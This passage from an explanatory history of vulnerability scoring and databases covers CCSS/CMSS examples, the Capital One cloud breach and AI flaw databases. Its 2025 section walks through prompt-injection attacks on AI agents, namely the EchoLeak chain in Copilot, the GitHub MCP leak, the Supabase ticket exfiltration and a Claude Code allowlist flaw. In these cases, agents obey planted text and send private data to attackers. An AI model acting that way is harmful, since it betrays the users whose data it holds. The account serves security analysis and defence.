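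The scoring system distinguishes two ways a bad setting can cause harm. In *active* exploitation, someone takes advantage of the setting, for example by opening a sensitive file that the system lets everyone read. In *passive* exploitation, the setting prevents something that ought to happen. If a system fails to record security events, for example, the records are missing whether or not anyone attacks. The distinction does not enter the equations directly, but it affects how an analyst chooses the values. A passive issue always gets the rating for the easiest attack, because the harm occurs without anyone having to do anything.

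The *base score* describes the issue in general, without regard to a particular organisation. It uses six measures, each with three possible values:

| Measure | Values |
|---|---|
| Access vector: how close the attacker has to be | Local 0.395; neighbouring network 0.646; any network 1.0 |
| Authentication: how many times the attacker has to log in | Two or more 0.45; once 0.56; none 0.704 |
| Access complexity: how difficult the attack is | High 0.35; medium 0.61; low 0.71 |
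| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), rated separately | None 0; partial 0.275; complete 0.660 |

Integrity means that information is trustworthy and unaltered, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. The equations, taken unchanged from the version of CVSS then in use, are:

- Exploitability = 20 × access vector × authentication × access complexity
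- Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
- Base score = 1.176 × (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5)

The score is 0 if the impact is 0, and otherwise it is rounded to one decimal place. The impact equation multiplies together what remains after each loss, so a second or third loss adds less than the first.

Two optional scores adjust the result. The *temporal score* reflects how often attackers exploit the issue and what protections exist other than changing the setting. The CVSS temporal score was instead based on exploit code, patches and whether the flaw was real. Those criteria did not suit configuration issues, which are already known to exist and can be exploited without special code. The *environmental score* adapts the rating to one organisation, using factors such as how many of its machines have the issue, how attractive they are to attackers, which protections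 it has installed and how much damage an attack would do.

### Automatic logon in numbers

The most detailed example in the CCSS report is CCE-2776-3, the Windows XP setting that logs a user in automatically when the computer starts. When it is enabled, anyone who can reach the computer and turn it on has that user's access.

The attacker must be at the machine, does not need to log in, and faces no real difficulty. Exploitability is therefore 20 × 0.395 × 0.704 × 0.71, or about 3.95. Assuming an ordinary user account, the attacker causes a partial loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each leaves 0.725 of the original value, so the impact is 10.41 × (1 − 0.725³), or about 6.44. The base score is:

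1.176 × (0.6 × 6.44 + 0.4 × 3.95 − 1.5) = 4.6

For the temporal score, Scarfone and Mell assumed that attacks were rare, which multiplies exploitability by 0.8. They also assumed that measures such as locking up the computer gave moderate protection, which multiplies exploitability by a further 0.6. Together, these assumptions lower exploitability to about 1.90 and the score to 3.7.

They then imagined an organisation in which few machines had the setting, attackers had little interest in them, and physical security was limited. Each of these three conditions multiplies exploitability by 0.8. The environmental score still includes the 0.8 for rare attacks but uses the local estimate of protection instead of the general one, so exploitability is 3.95 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.62.

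But most users in this organisation had full control of their machines, so an intruder would have it too. All three losses became complete. The organisation cared less about availability, which halved the weight of that loss, and expected some wider damage, which multiplied the impact by 1.25. The result was about 12.0, which the equation caps at 10. The environmental score is:

1.176 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.62 − 1.5) = 6.1

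If the organisation had given its users ordinary accounts and changed nothing else, the same equations would give 4.0. The 2.1-point difference comes entirely from how much authority the users have. CCSS could therefore represent excessive authority in a way that a general product score could not, provided an analyst knew about it and entered it by hand.

### What the configuration scores leave out

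An analyst using CCSS must score each issue as if no other vulnerability existed. The one exception is a setting that has no effect unless another is switched on, in which case the analyst assumes the other is on. Base scores count only direct harm to the system with the bad setting. If a shared folder lets an attacker plant a malicious program, the base score excludes the damage to everyone who later runs it. Scarfone and Mell explained that this damage depends on how other, unknown systems are configured, so an analyst could only leave it unknown or assume the worst. They thought neither would produce an accurate score.

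That rule is sensible for a score meant to apply everywhere, but it excludes much of the danger in combinations. Suppose an analyst scored only the office assistant's freedom to send web requests and judged that this freedom caused no direct loss. The impact and the base score would both be 0. The environmental score would also be 0, because its equation has the same multiplier, which is 0 whenever the base impact is 0. A firm could not correct the result by entering the value of its salary file.

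Settings also differ from flaws in that they can be wrong in two directions. The report scores a lockout that ends too soon at 1.2, because it makes guessing passwords slightly easier, and a lockout that lasts too long at 2.1, because it keeps legitimate users out. An organisation must compare the actual setting with its policy to know which score applies.

Consistent scoring proved difficult even in the report's own examples. One example concerns a Solaris file that lists who may schedule commands to run automatically. If an unauthorised user can edit the file, the explanation mentions only a partial loss of integrity, but the calculation also includes partial losses of confidentiality and availability. The published score is 4.6, whereas following the explanation would give 2.1. Analysts at the NVD tested the system on many configuration entries before publication, but the report does not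 say how often they agreed with each other.

### Features that attackers misuse

*The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012) addressed dangerous conditions that arise from useful features an attacker can misuse, rather than from flaws or security settings. Such a feature depends on a *trust assumption*, something its designer took for granted and an attacker can violate. For instance, the designer of an email program that can display links assumes that people will not receive deceptive links and click on them.

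Whether the authors would class a vulnerability as misuse or as a configuration issue depends on what the relevant setting controls. Switching off all web-style formatting in email removes a useful feature along with its risks, so they would class a vulnerability that depends on that formatting as misuse. A fraud warning that has been switched off would be a configuration issue, because that setting affects only security.

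CMSS uses the same base equations as CCSS, with guidance suited to misuse. When an attack depends on persuading someone, its complexity reflects how many steps that person must take and how suspicious those steps would seem. An attack that needs only a click on a link has medium complexity because clicking links is ordinary, while one that requires the victim to find, download and install a program has high complexity.

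One example is a link that appears to lead to a bank but opens an imitation of its website. The attacker can be anywhere and does not have to log in, so exploitability is 20 × 1.0 × 0.704 × 0.61, or about 8.59. The authors recorded a partial loss of integrity, because the link does not lead where it claims to, and no other loss. The impact is 10.41 × 0.275, or about 2.86, and the base score is:

1.176 × (0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 8.59 − 1.5) = 4.3

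Such a website is usually meant to steal a password, but CMSS treats the theft as an indirect effect of clicking the link. Counting the theft as a partial loss of confidentiality would raise the score to 5.8.

The adjustments can affect the score more than the choice of feature does. Tools that block known fraudulent sites lower the score from a base of 4.3 to a temporal score of 2.7. The environmental score is 5.5 for an organisation with many vulnerable machines that attackers particularly want to reach, and for which integrity and confidentiality are especially important. A malicious file that seems to come from a friend through a messaging program has the same base score, but its environmental score is 2.8 for the sample organisation used in that case.

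The Address Resolution Protocol, which computers on a local network use to find each other, is another example. It accepts replies without verifying them, so an attacker on the network can send false ones to redirect or disrupt traffic. Its base score is 4.8. LeMay and colleagues note that designers standardised the protocol over 25 years earlier, when threats were very different. A feature can thus become more dangerous without any change to its code, much as the Tymshare compiler did when staff gave it a new permission.

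The gap between 4.8 and 4.3 is too small to determine which problem to fix first. The authors warn that differences below 0.5 are not meant to be significant, because the equations came from judgement rather than measurement. The scores are also ordinal. They rank problems but do not measure the distance between them, so a score of 10 does not mean that a problem is twice as bad as one rated 5.

Prompt injection fits the definition of feature misuse quite well. The office assistant's mail-summary feature depends on the assumption that text in a message will not act as a command, and a stranger's email can violate that assumption. CMSS would still require an analyst to score this feature separately from the assistant's access to files and the web.

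### What became of the schemes

CCE was used the most in practice. According to MITRE's *About CCE*, Microsoft included CCE identifiers in its security guides for Windows Server 2008 and Office 2007, and they were the main identifiers in the data files for the US government's standard desktop configuration. NIST had also approved many products as conforming to the CCE part of SCAP.

MITRE then stopped running the project and transferred its maintenance and development to NIST in February 2013, according to MITRE's *Terms of Use*. MITRE's later list of former projects describes CCE as active under NIST, although the archived website describes activity as "suspended".

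Official requirements helped to keep CCE in use. In 2019 Red Hat discussed, in a bug report, adding CCE identifiers to the security content for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8. Government security baselines required that content to follow SCAP 1.2, and NIST had told Red Hat that it did not yet pass. This is good evidence that at least one large supplier needed the identifiers to meet a standard, but weaker evidence that administrators found them useful day to day.

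NIST's *Common Configuration Enumeration (CCE)* page, last updated in December 2025, also mentions identifiers in NIST's security settings for Apple's macOS. That date does not show when NIST last added an entry. NIST's *CCE FAQs* explain that NIST updates the list for each platform separately, as necessary, and dates each file, so the list has no single version date.

The scoring systems had a weaker start. Both reports state that their data was "not yet directly useful" to organisations making decisions. For CCSS, somebody first had to score the configuration issues in major products and share the results, and the authors hoped that software suppliers would begin this work. NIST included CCSS in version 1.2 of SCAP, but this did not supply the missing scores. NIST's description of a CCE entry still lists five parts, none of which is a severity score.

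CMSS had a more basic problem, because nobody had compiled a dictionary of feature misuses for analysts to score. LeMay and colleagues called such a dictionary the most important missing element. CVE listed known flaws and CCE listed settings that software could check, but listing misuses would require people to identify the assumptions behind each feature, many of which its designers had never stated.

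Both reports also acknowledged that they lacked a standard way to record how one vulnerability depends on another, or to combine flaws, settings and misuse into a measurement of a whole system. Attack-graph researchers had already represented these dependencies as rules, but the scoring systems did not include them.

Besides these documented obstacles, the effort involved probably discouraged use, since a single setting could need several base scores and every organisation had to make its own adjustments. Checklists were an easier alternative. An administrator who must meet an official baseline has to correct a failed setting whether it scores 2 or 6, so a severity score may be of little use except for deciding what to fix first.

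## 2017 to 2024: cloud services and the first databases of AI flaws

The configuration checklists of the 2000s suited organisations that owned their computers and could inspect every setting. In cloud computing, a customer rents storage, processing power or software from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider runs the machines, while the customer decides who may open which files and which connections to allow. Either can create a dangerous condition, and removing it sometimes requires both to act.

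CVE at first left out most flaws in these services. Seifried and Chin (2018), in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*, explained that under CVE's INC3 rule, a vulnerability should get an identifier only if customers controlled or could install the affected product. The rule therefore covered a flaw in sales software on a company's own server but generally excluded one in an online service that did the same job.

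Dropping the rule would have solved only part of the problem. Scanners often rely on version numbers, but Chin and Seifried (2018) noted in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 2* that cloud providers may not use them, and usually keep them private if they do. Customers also cannot patch the provider's software. Often their only real decision is whether to keep using the service, so Chin and Seifried wanted records to include information that would help them decide.

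If the provider repairs a flaw before announcing it, customers may have nothing to do, though they could still learn from a record that strangers might have read their data the month before. The CVE Board (2025) was still planning a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs" that January, although rules in force since August 2024 barred CNAs from deciding whether to assign a CVE ID based on the type of technology alone.

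### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied credit card applications from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), she scanned AWS customers' servers, not just Capital One's, for badly configured web application firewalls, which are programs that filter requests to a website. The faulty settings let outsiders run commands on the servers.

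Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes a file posted online under Thompson's name. It contained three commands, which Capital One tested and found to work:

1. The first obtained security credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF stands for web application firewall.
2. The second used that account to list Capital One's storage folders. The file named more than 700.
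3. The third copied data from the folders that the account had permission to read.

AWS believed that Thompson had used *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider could not send directly. The request probably went to AWS's metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials to software on a rented machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software on that machine can reach the service, but this restriction did not help because the request came from Capital One's own server. The server was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing records.

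The credentials were useful only because of what the account could do. A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications, and Capital One told the FBI that this account did not normally list the storage folders. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter in which AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, described the account's permissions as "likely broader than intended".

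The attack therefore needed a firewall that let the commands through, a metadata service that gave credentials to any request from the machine, and an account with too much access. Capital One controlled the firewall settings and the account, while AWS controlled the metadata service.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden argued that AWS shared the blame and was selling "defective services". Google had protected its cloud against forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and a researcher had publicly demonstrated the problem on AWS in 2014. Schmidt had already told Wyden in his August letter that forgery was not the main cause, because an attacker who had got through the firewall could have reached the data in other ways.

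AWS released a second version of the metadata service that November. It requires software to first obtain a token, using a kind of request that many forgery attacks cannot send. *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (Unangst, 2019) quotes the announcement, in which AWS still called the existing version "fully secure". The old service worked as documented, but its design made a customer's mistake much more damaging, and only AWS could change the design for everyone.

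Capital One estimated that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on a public website.

The bank was one of many victims. In *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeal court found that Thompson had obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, stolen data from at least 30 of them and caused at least $40 million in damage. She copied data only where the credentials allowed it, so tighter permissions may have protected some of the other organisations. The court did not explain why she took nothing from them.

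The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) criticises the bank for moving to the cloud in about 2015 without an effective way to assess the risks, and for an internal audit that missed many weaknesses. The order does not mention a defective product. When it announced the fine, the OCC (2020) also criticised the bank for not correcting the problems quickly enough.

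### Two databases for what CVE missed

The security company Wiz found several cloud flaws in 2021 that left customers and providers unsure who should do what. Wiz's *Security industry call to action* (2021) describes three cases:

- AWS had given customers of one service an access policy that was too broad. Any other user of the service could read the files of a customer who had adopted it. AWS corrected the policy for new customers, but changing it for existing ones might have broken their systems, so it emailed them and asked them to do it themselves.
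- Microsoft had silently installed a program called OMI on customers' virtual machines. Its flaws had CVE identifiers and a patch, but the records did not name the cloud services that installed it, so customers did not know they had it.
- Microsoft's database service Cosmos DB leaked customers' access keys. Microsoft asked customers to replace their keys, which in some cases meant changing their own programs.

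None of this work fits well in a record whose usual remedy is a new version. An email can also reach the wrong person, and it gives a security team no shared identifier for tracking who has done what. Wiz proposed a public database in which providers would report each issue with an identifier, a severity rating and instructions for detecting and correcting it.

Jericho (2021) recalls in *Reflections on CVE approach for cloud vulnerabilities* that the Open Security Foundation started a similar cloud catalogue, Cloutage, in 2010, when it was already struggling to find volunteers for two other databases.

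Wiz launched the Cloud Vulnerability Database in June 2022, using a list of providers' security mistakes compiled by the researcher Scott Piper. SoS-VO's *New Vulnerability Database Catalogs Cloud Security Issues* reported about 70 entries at launch. According to Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, contributors should provide a description, public references, credit to the discoverers and a severity estimate. The project also aims to list the exact steps customers can take to find or prevent each problem in their own systems. It was still accepting contributions in March 2026, but it relies on volunteers and public disclosures instead of the provider reports that Wiz originally wanted.

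The Global Security Database had broader aims. Kurt Seifried and Josh Bressers, who had both handled CVE assignments at Red Hat, had spent years trying to expand CVE, first from within the program and then alongside it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why We Created the Global Security Database* (2022) explains why they started again. CVE began before cloud services and open-source packages were widespread, its coverage of services was still unclear, and outsiders could not easily see what happened to a request. One of their examples was the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a component that programs use to keep logs. The CVE record named one package, although thousands of suppliers shipped it inside their own products.

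Some of the new records looked much like the old ones. The Global Security Database's *GSD-2023-1000936* (2023) describes a change to the Linux kernel and names the product and the version that contains the fix. A program created the entry, with a warning that nobody had yet proved the problem's impact or shown that an attack was plausible. Automation helped produce more records, but this one does not describe how anyone had configured or connected a system.

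By February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance had made the database and its tools read-only public archives on GitHub. The narrower database has lasted longer, likely in part because it collects information customers cannot easily get elsewhere, whereas much of the Global Security Database overlapped with CVE.

### What one entry represents in three AI databases

Databases of AI problems developed separately. Their founders first had to decide whether to record weaknesses, harm or attacks, because a model can discriminate against people, give dangerous advice or make things up without anyone attacking it.

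The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that it separates vulnerabilities from reports, which are specific examples, and one vulnerability can have several reports. This report concerns a small language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative:

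| Field | AVID-2025-R0002 |
|---|---|
| Description | Geopolitical bias in sentiment analysis for neutral phrases |
| Details | The model gives biased ratings of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]". A tweet in March 2022 pointed this out, using India and Iraq as examples, and the model's documentation now lists it as a known bias |
| Reference | The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
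| Risk domain | Ethics (the other domains are security and performance) |
| Subcategories | E0100, bias and discrimination; E0101, group fairness |
| Lifecycle stage | L06, deployment |

This entry would fit poorly in CVE, because the flaw it describes does not give anyone access to anything. But AVID's taxonomy also covers familiar security problems, including stolen models, poisoned training data and interfaces that permit too much.

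The "deployment" label places the problem at a stage in the model's development and use, but the entry does not describe any particular deployment. A film website that used the model to sort reviews and a bank that used it to sort complaints would share an entry, even though a biased rating might do much more harm at the bank. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that AVID does not currently cover deployment or operation.

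AVID's website listed 40 vulnerabilities, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports, the latest two from 2025. The numbers are probably small because few people submit entries, not because AI systems have few weaknesses.

The AI Incident Database records *incidents*, which are alleged harms or near-harms involving an AI system, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a face recognition match contributing to a wrongful arrest. Its main fields cover the date, what happened, the system involved, the organisation alleged to have deployed it, and the people harmed or nearly harmed. In March 2026 it had 5,499 processed reports of 1,366 incidents.

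Volunteers can also classify an incident by type of harm or technical cause. One classification scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts an event as AI harm only if somebody or something suffered harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these optional fields inconsistently, and most records have only the main fields. The database is therefore better evidence that certain harms happen than of what caused them.

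ATLAS, which MITRE maintains, records methods of attack. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each entry describes a *technique*, such as prompt injection, poisoning a model's training data, or altering an image so that a model misidentifies it. ATLAS groups techniques by *tactic*, the purpose they serve. Repeated use of a technique adds no entries, so the number of entries does not measure how common attacks are.

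If the office assistant leaked salaries after reading a stranger's email, each database could hold a different part of the story:

| Database | One entry represents | What it might record |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | A weakness | The model follows instructions in material it reads |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event | The salaries leaked from a named firm |
| ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Attackers can put instructions in material that an AI system will read |

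### Reporting flaws that are not security defects

These databases collect information that is already public. They don't set rules for whom a researcher should tell first or whether the developer has to respond. In software security, *coordinated disclosure* means the discoverer tells the supplier privately and allows time to fix the vulnerability before publishing. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a version for AI that would cover any flaw in a model, not only security vulnerabilities.

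This raises the problem of deciding what counts as a flaw. If a model writes a rude poem, its developer may call that a feature. Under the proposal, developers would publish extended *model cards*, documents that state a model's purpose and limits. Researchers could then report behaviour that contradicted the card, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The range of reportable problems would grow as people discovered new ones.

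*To Err is AI* (2024), by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes a public trial that followed at the DEF CON hacker conference that August. There, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could earn money by showing that the model's documentation needed to disclose something about its purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the reports, so the trial did not test the independent panel in the original proposal. It did show that a developer can resolve a valid report by changing only the documentation.

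Shayne Longpre and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for a standard report form, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. They also wanted a way to send one report to several companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. CVE reports usually go through the supplier of the affected product, which works poorly when a flaw affects several suppliers.

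The coordination centre CERT/CC had already handled both ordinary and unusual AI problems. In April 2024 it published a note about a flaw in Keras, a tool for building AI models. A malicious model file could run an attacker's code when someone loaded it. The note listed the affected versions, the flaw had a CVE identifier, and users could protect themselves by upgrading and not loading untrusted models.

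In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note warning that attackers could make a whole class of models misclassify things if they could influence the input, as when somebody alters a road sign to fool a car. The weakness came from the standard method of training, so CERT/CC had no faulty product to name and no single supplier to contact, and it knew of no practical solution. The impact, it added, would depend on the model's purpose and the system around it. CERT/CC therefore could not tell the operator of a particular system whether that system was in danger.

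### Whether any of them could describe the whole arrangement

A useful record of the Capital One exposure would have shown that outsiders could send commands to a particular server, that the server could obtain a particular account's credentials, and that the account could read folders of credit card applications. It would have needed updating whenever someone changed a permission.

The Cloud Vulnerability Database comes closest to this. For AWS's overly broad policy, it can give every customer a way to search for the bad setting. But it catalogues providers' mistakes, so it doesn't cover the Capital One case, where the firewall settings and permissions were the customer's own.

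Someone could describe the office assistant's access to mail, files and the web in the free text of the AI databases, and the AI Incident Database also accepts *issues*, meaning harms that have not happened yet. However, none of the main fields is for permissions or connections, so a program could not search for other firms with the same dangerous combination or detect when this firm had fixed it. A flaw report would better capture how to reproduce the leak, but it would normally go to the model's developer, who cannot change the firm's permissions.

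Adding the missing fields would also help attackers. An up-to-date public record of which server could read which folders would have shown Thompson how to reach them. Capital One would have had good reason to keep that record private until it had removed the access, and other banks could not have used the names of its accounts and folders anyway.

Yet her scanner found the same kind of mistake at many organisations, so the general pattern was worth publishing even if the details of each case were not. A public entry could have described a firewall that forwards outsiders' requests and runs on a machine whose account can read sensitive data, and explained how to look for one. Each company would then have had to check its own firewall and the account's permissions, and again whenever either changed.

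## 2025: AI agents turn combinations of working parts into attacks

Paige Thompson had to scan the internet for badly configured firewalls before she could run commands on a bank's server, but someone attacking an AI agent may only need to write a message that the agent will read. With this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker can direct tools that the user installed, approved and depends on.

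What the attacker gains depends on which tools are combined, as with the office assistant that leaked salaries. MCP makes it easy to connect tools from different makers, so a combination may exist in only one office and be known only to its user.

Reviewing each tool's code isn't enough to show that the combination is safe. Tencent security researchers Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that an MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can have coding errors like any other software. But an agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document shows up only when someone runs the agent and interacts with it.

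### Three abilities that add up to a leak

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users not to give one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

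The office assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent the leak. Willison does not rely on the model to refuse hostile instructions. He is suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a message that fails.

A user can easily meet the condition by accident. An email tool provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send the user a message. Loading an image can be enough to send the data out, since the image's web address can contain stolen information.

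Each new tool can also multiply the number of routes for a theft. The office assistant, for example, had four routes because it had two ways in and two ways out. The new tool's documentation could not list the extra routes, because they depend on what else the user has connected.

Willison's condition covers only data theft. An agent that reads text from strangers and can delete files might do serious damage even if it has no way to send data out.

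Willison listed 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and three more from the previous few weeks. Suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the stolen data left. A company can do this when it controls the whole product, but no company can do it for a user who has combined tools from several suppliers.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

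Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat history. Researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how it functioned, and in January 2025 they told Microsoft that a single email could make it leak data. They called the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a chain that works roughly as follows:

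1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that seem to be meant for a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection does not catch it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot looks for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it fails to recognise the form of this one.
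4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch content from other sites. That service passes the information to the attacker's server.

Copilot was another confused deputy, and the list of approved addresses failed because one of them forwarded data.

Aim described EchoLeak as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long message that covered many workplace topics. They could also get Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, which would have made the theft hard to notice.

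Microsoft could break the chain because it ran every part except the attacker's server. Doing so still took five months, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss attributed some of the delay to the time needed to involve the right teams and explain such a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft replied that it had updated its products and that customers were unaffected and did not need to do anything.

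Microsoft also assigned an identifier, CVE-2025-32711. The record, republished by GCVE (2025), is tagged as covering a service that only the supplier hosts, and it has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the NVD scored it 7.5. They agreed on how easy it was to exploit, but only Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

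It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator's setting that would have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, links the risk to Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting had worked here, customers could have kept untrusted content away from Copilot, but Copilot could not have helped them with messages from clients.

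EchoLeak therefore combines an exposure with two fairly conventional faults: a gap in the link filter and a Teams service that could relay data to outsiders. Microsoft could repair both faults without stopping agents from processing trusted and untrusted material together, which Gruss considers the basic design flaw.

### The GitHub leak

GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Anyone can open an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and opening one is enough to start the attack described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

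The security company's researchers set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They planted instructions in an issue on the game and then, acting as the owner, asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, looked through the private repositories and proposed a change to the public one. Anyone could read the text of that change, which included information about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

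This attack involved only tools the user could trust, unlike *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with a tool or its description. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. It described the problem as architectural and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve it by patching the server.

Invariant Labs instead recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and proposed limiting each session to one repository. Under that rule, an agent that had read the game's issues could not then open a private repository. The rule would also prevent an agent from copying a harmless function from one project to another at a developer's request.

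Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the leak depended on a user who had chosen to allow every call or who approved calls without reading them. Invariant Labs reports that many people choose "Always Allow" but does not estimate how many. It also sells tools that detect and block such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem seeming common.

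Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page by the maker of another security tool, lists no CVE for the leak and reports no official response from GitHub. Later changes to the server addressed parts of the problem, although GitHub's announcements do not mention Invariant Labs. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls that would expose detectable secrets, such as login credentials, in public repositories. It acknowledged that this would not prevent leaks of other data, so the salary and the plan to move would probably still have leaked.

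That December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and proposed changes before the model reads them. This would not stop instructions written in visible text. GitHub also introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which prevents the agent from seeing contributions to public repositories made by people who do not have permission to change the code. If the owner of the Pacman game had used it, the agent would not have seen a stranger's issue.

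GitHub could therefore do more on its server than Invariant Labs' conclusion might suggest. But users have to turn on lockdown mode, and it makes an agent less useful to maintainers of public projects because the agent can't read strangers' bug reports. The mode also covers only material from GitHub, so hostile text could still arrive through another tool.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have a defect. When several people used the same server, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026). The defect began in version 0.22.0, and GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2. It is the only entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), so that list includes a coding error in the safeguard but not the leak that the safeguard can help prevent.

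### The Supabase database

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack on a developer who connects a database to the coding assistant Cursor through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

An attacker posing as a customer files a support ticket that contains instructions. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor reads the attacker's ticket, follows the instructions, and copies a private table of access tokens for other services into a reply on the ticket. The attacker then reads the reply on the support page, as any customer would.

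The private table, the stranger's text and the route for leaking data were all in the same database, so one MCP server was enough to meet Willison's condition. That route was the ability to write where customers could see, and a firm that looked only for web requests and outgoing mail would have missed it.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented Cursor from writing the reply but not from reading the tokens. An assistant with another way to send data could still have leaked them.

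Supabase responded that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), stressing that it knew of no reported leak from a customer through MCP. It also rejected the idea that MCP bypasses *row-level security*, the rules that determine which records each user may see. Supabase explained that the database still enforces those rules, but an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here. General Analysis had described Cursor's account as one that bypasses all such rules. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a database can enforce its rules and still exempt a privileged account from them, in which case the rules would not have protected the person whose tokens leaked.

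Supabase had added warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to *production* data, the live data of real customers, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

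Supabase admitted that it had first wanted to dispute the way the demonstration was set up. It then accepted that many people who build apps with AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on live databases. Supabase did not host the MCP server at the time, so it could change the software, defaults and documentation, but each developer chose which database to connect and which account to use.

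### Two agents with faulty safeguards

CVE-2025-55284 allowed a similar theft. Claude Code normally asks its user to confirm risky actions, but it runs commands on its safe list without asking. Before version 1.0.4 that list was too broad, according to *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker who could get text into the agent's input could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation.

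All three parts of Willison's condition were present, but a safeguard that should have stopped the theft also failed. Anthropic could correct the default allowlist once for everyone. Standard installations updated themselves, and Anthropic later forced users off all versions before 1.0.24. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the flaw to the default allowlist in its title. The flaw scored 7.1 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 under the older version 3.

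If a user turned off confirmations in the corrected version, the same theft could become possible again, but a scanner that checked only the version number would report the machine as safe.

Salomon and colleagues mention one other defect, CVE-2025-55012, which was also in a safeguard, Zed's permission checks. Each product's supplier had promised a check and could repair it when it failed.

| Case | How the attack worked | Who could fix it | CVE |
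|---|---|---|---|
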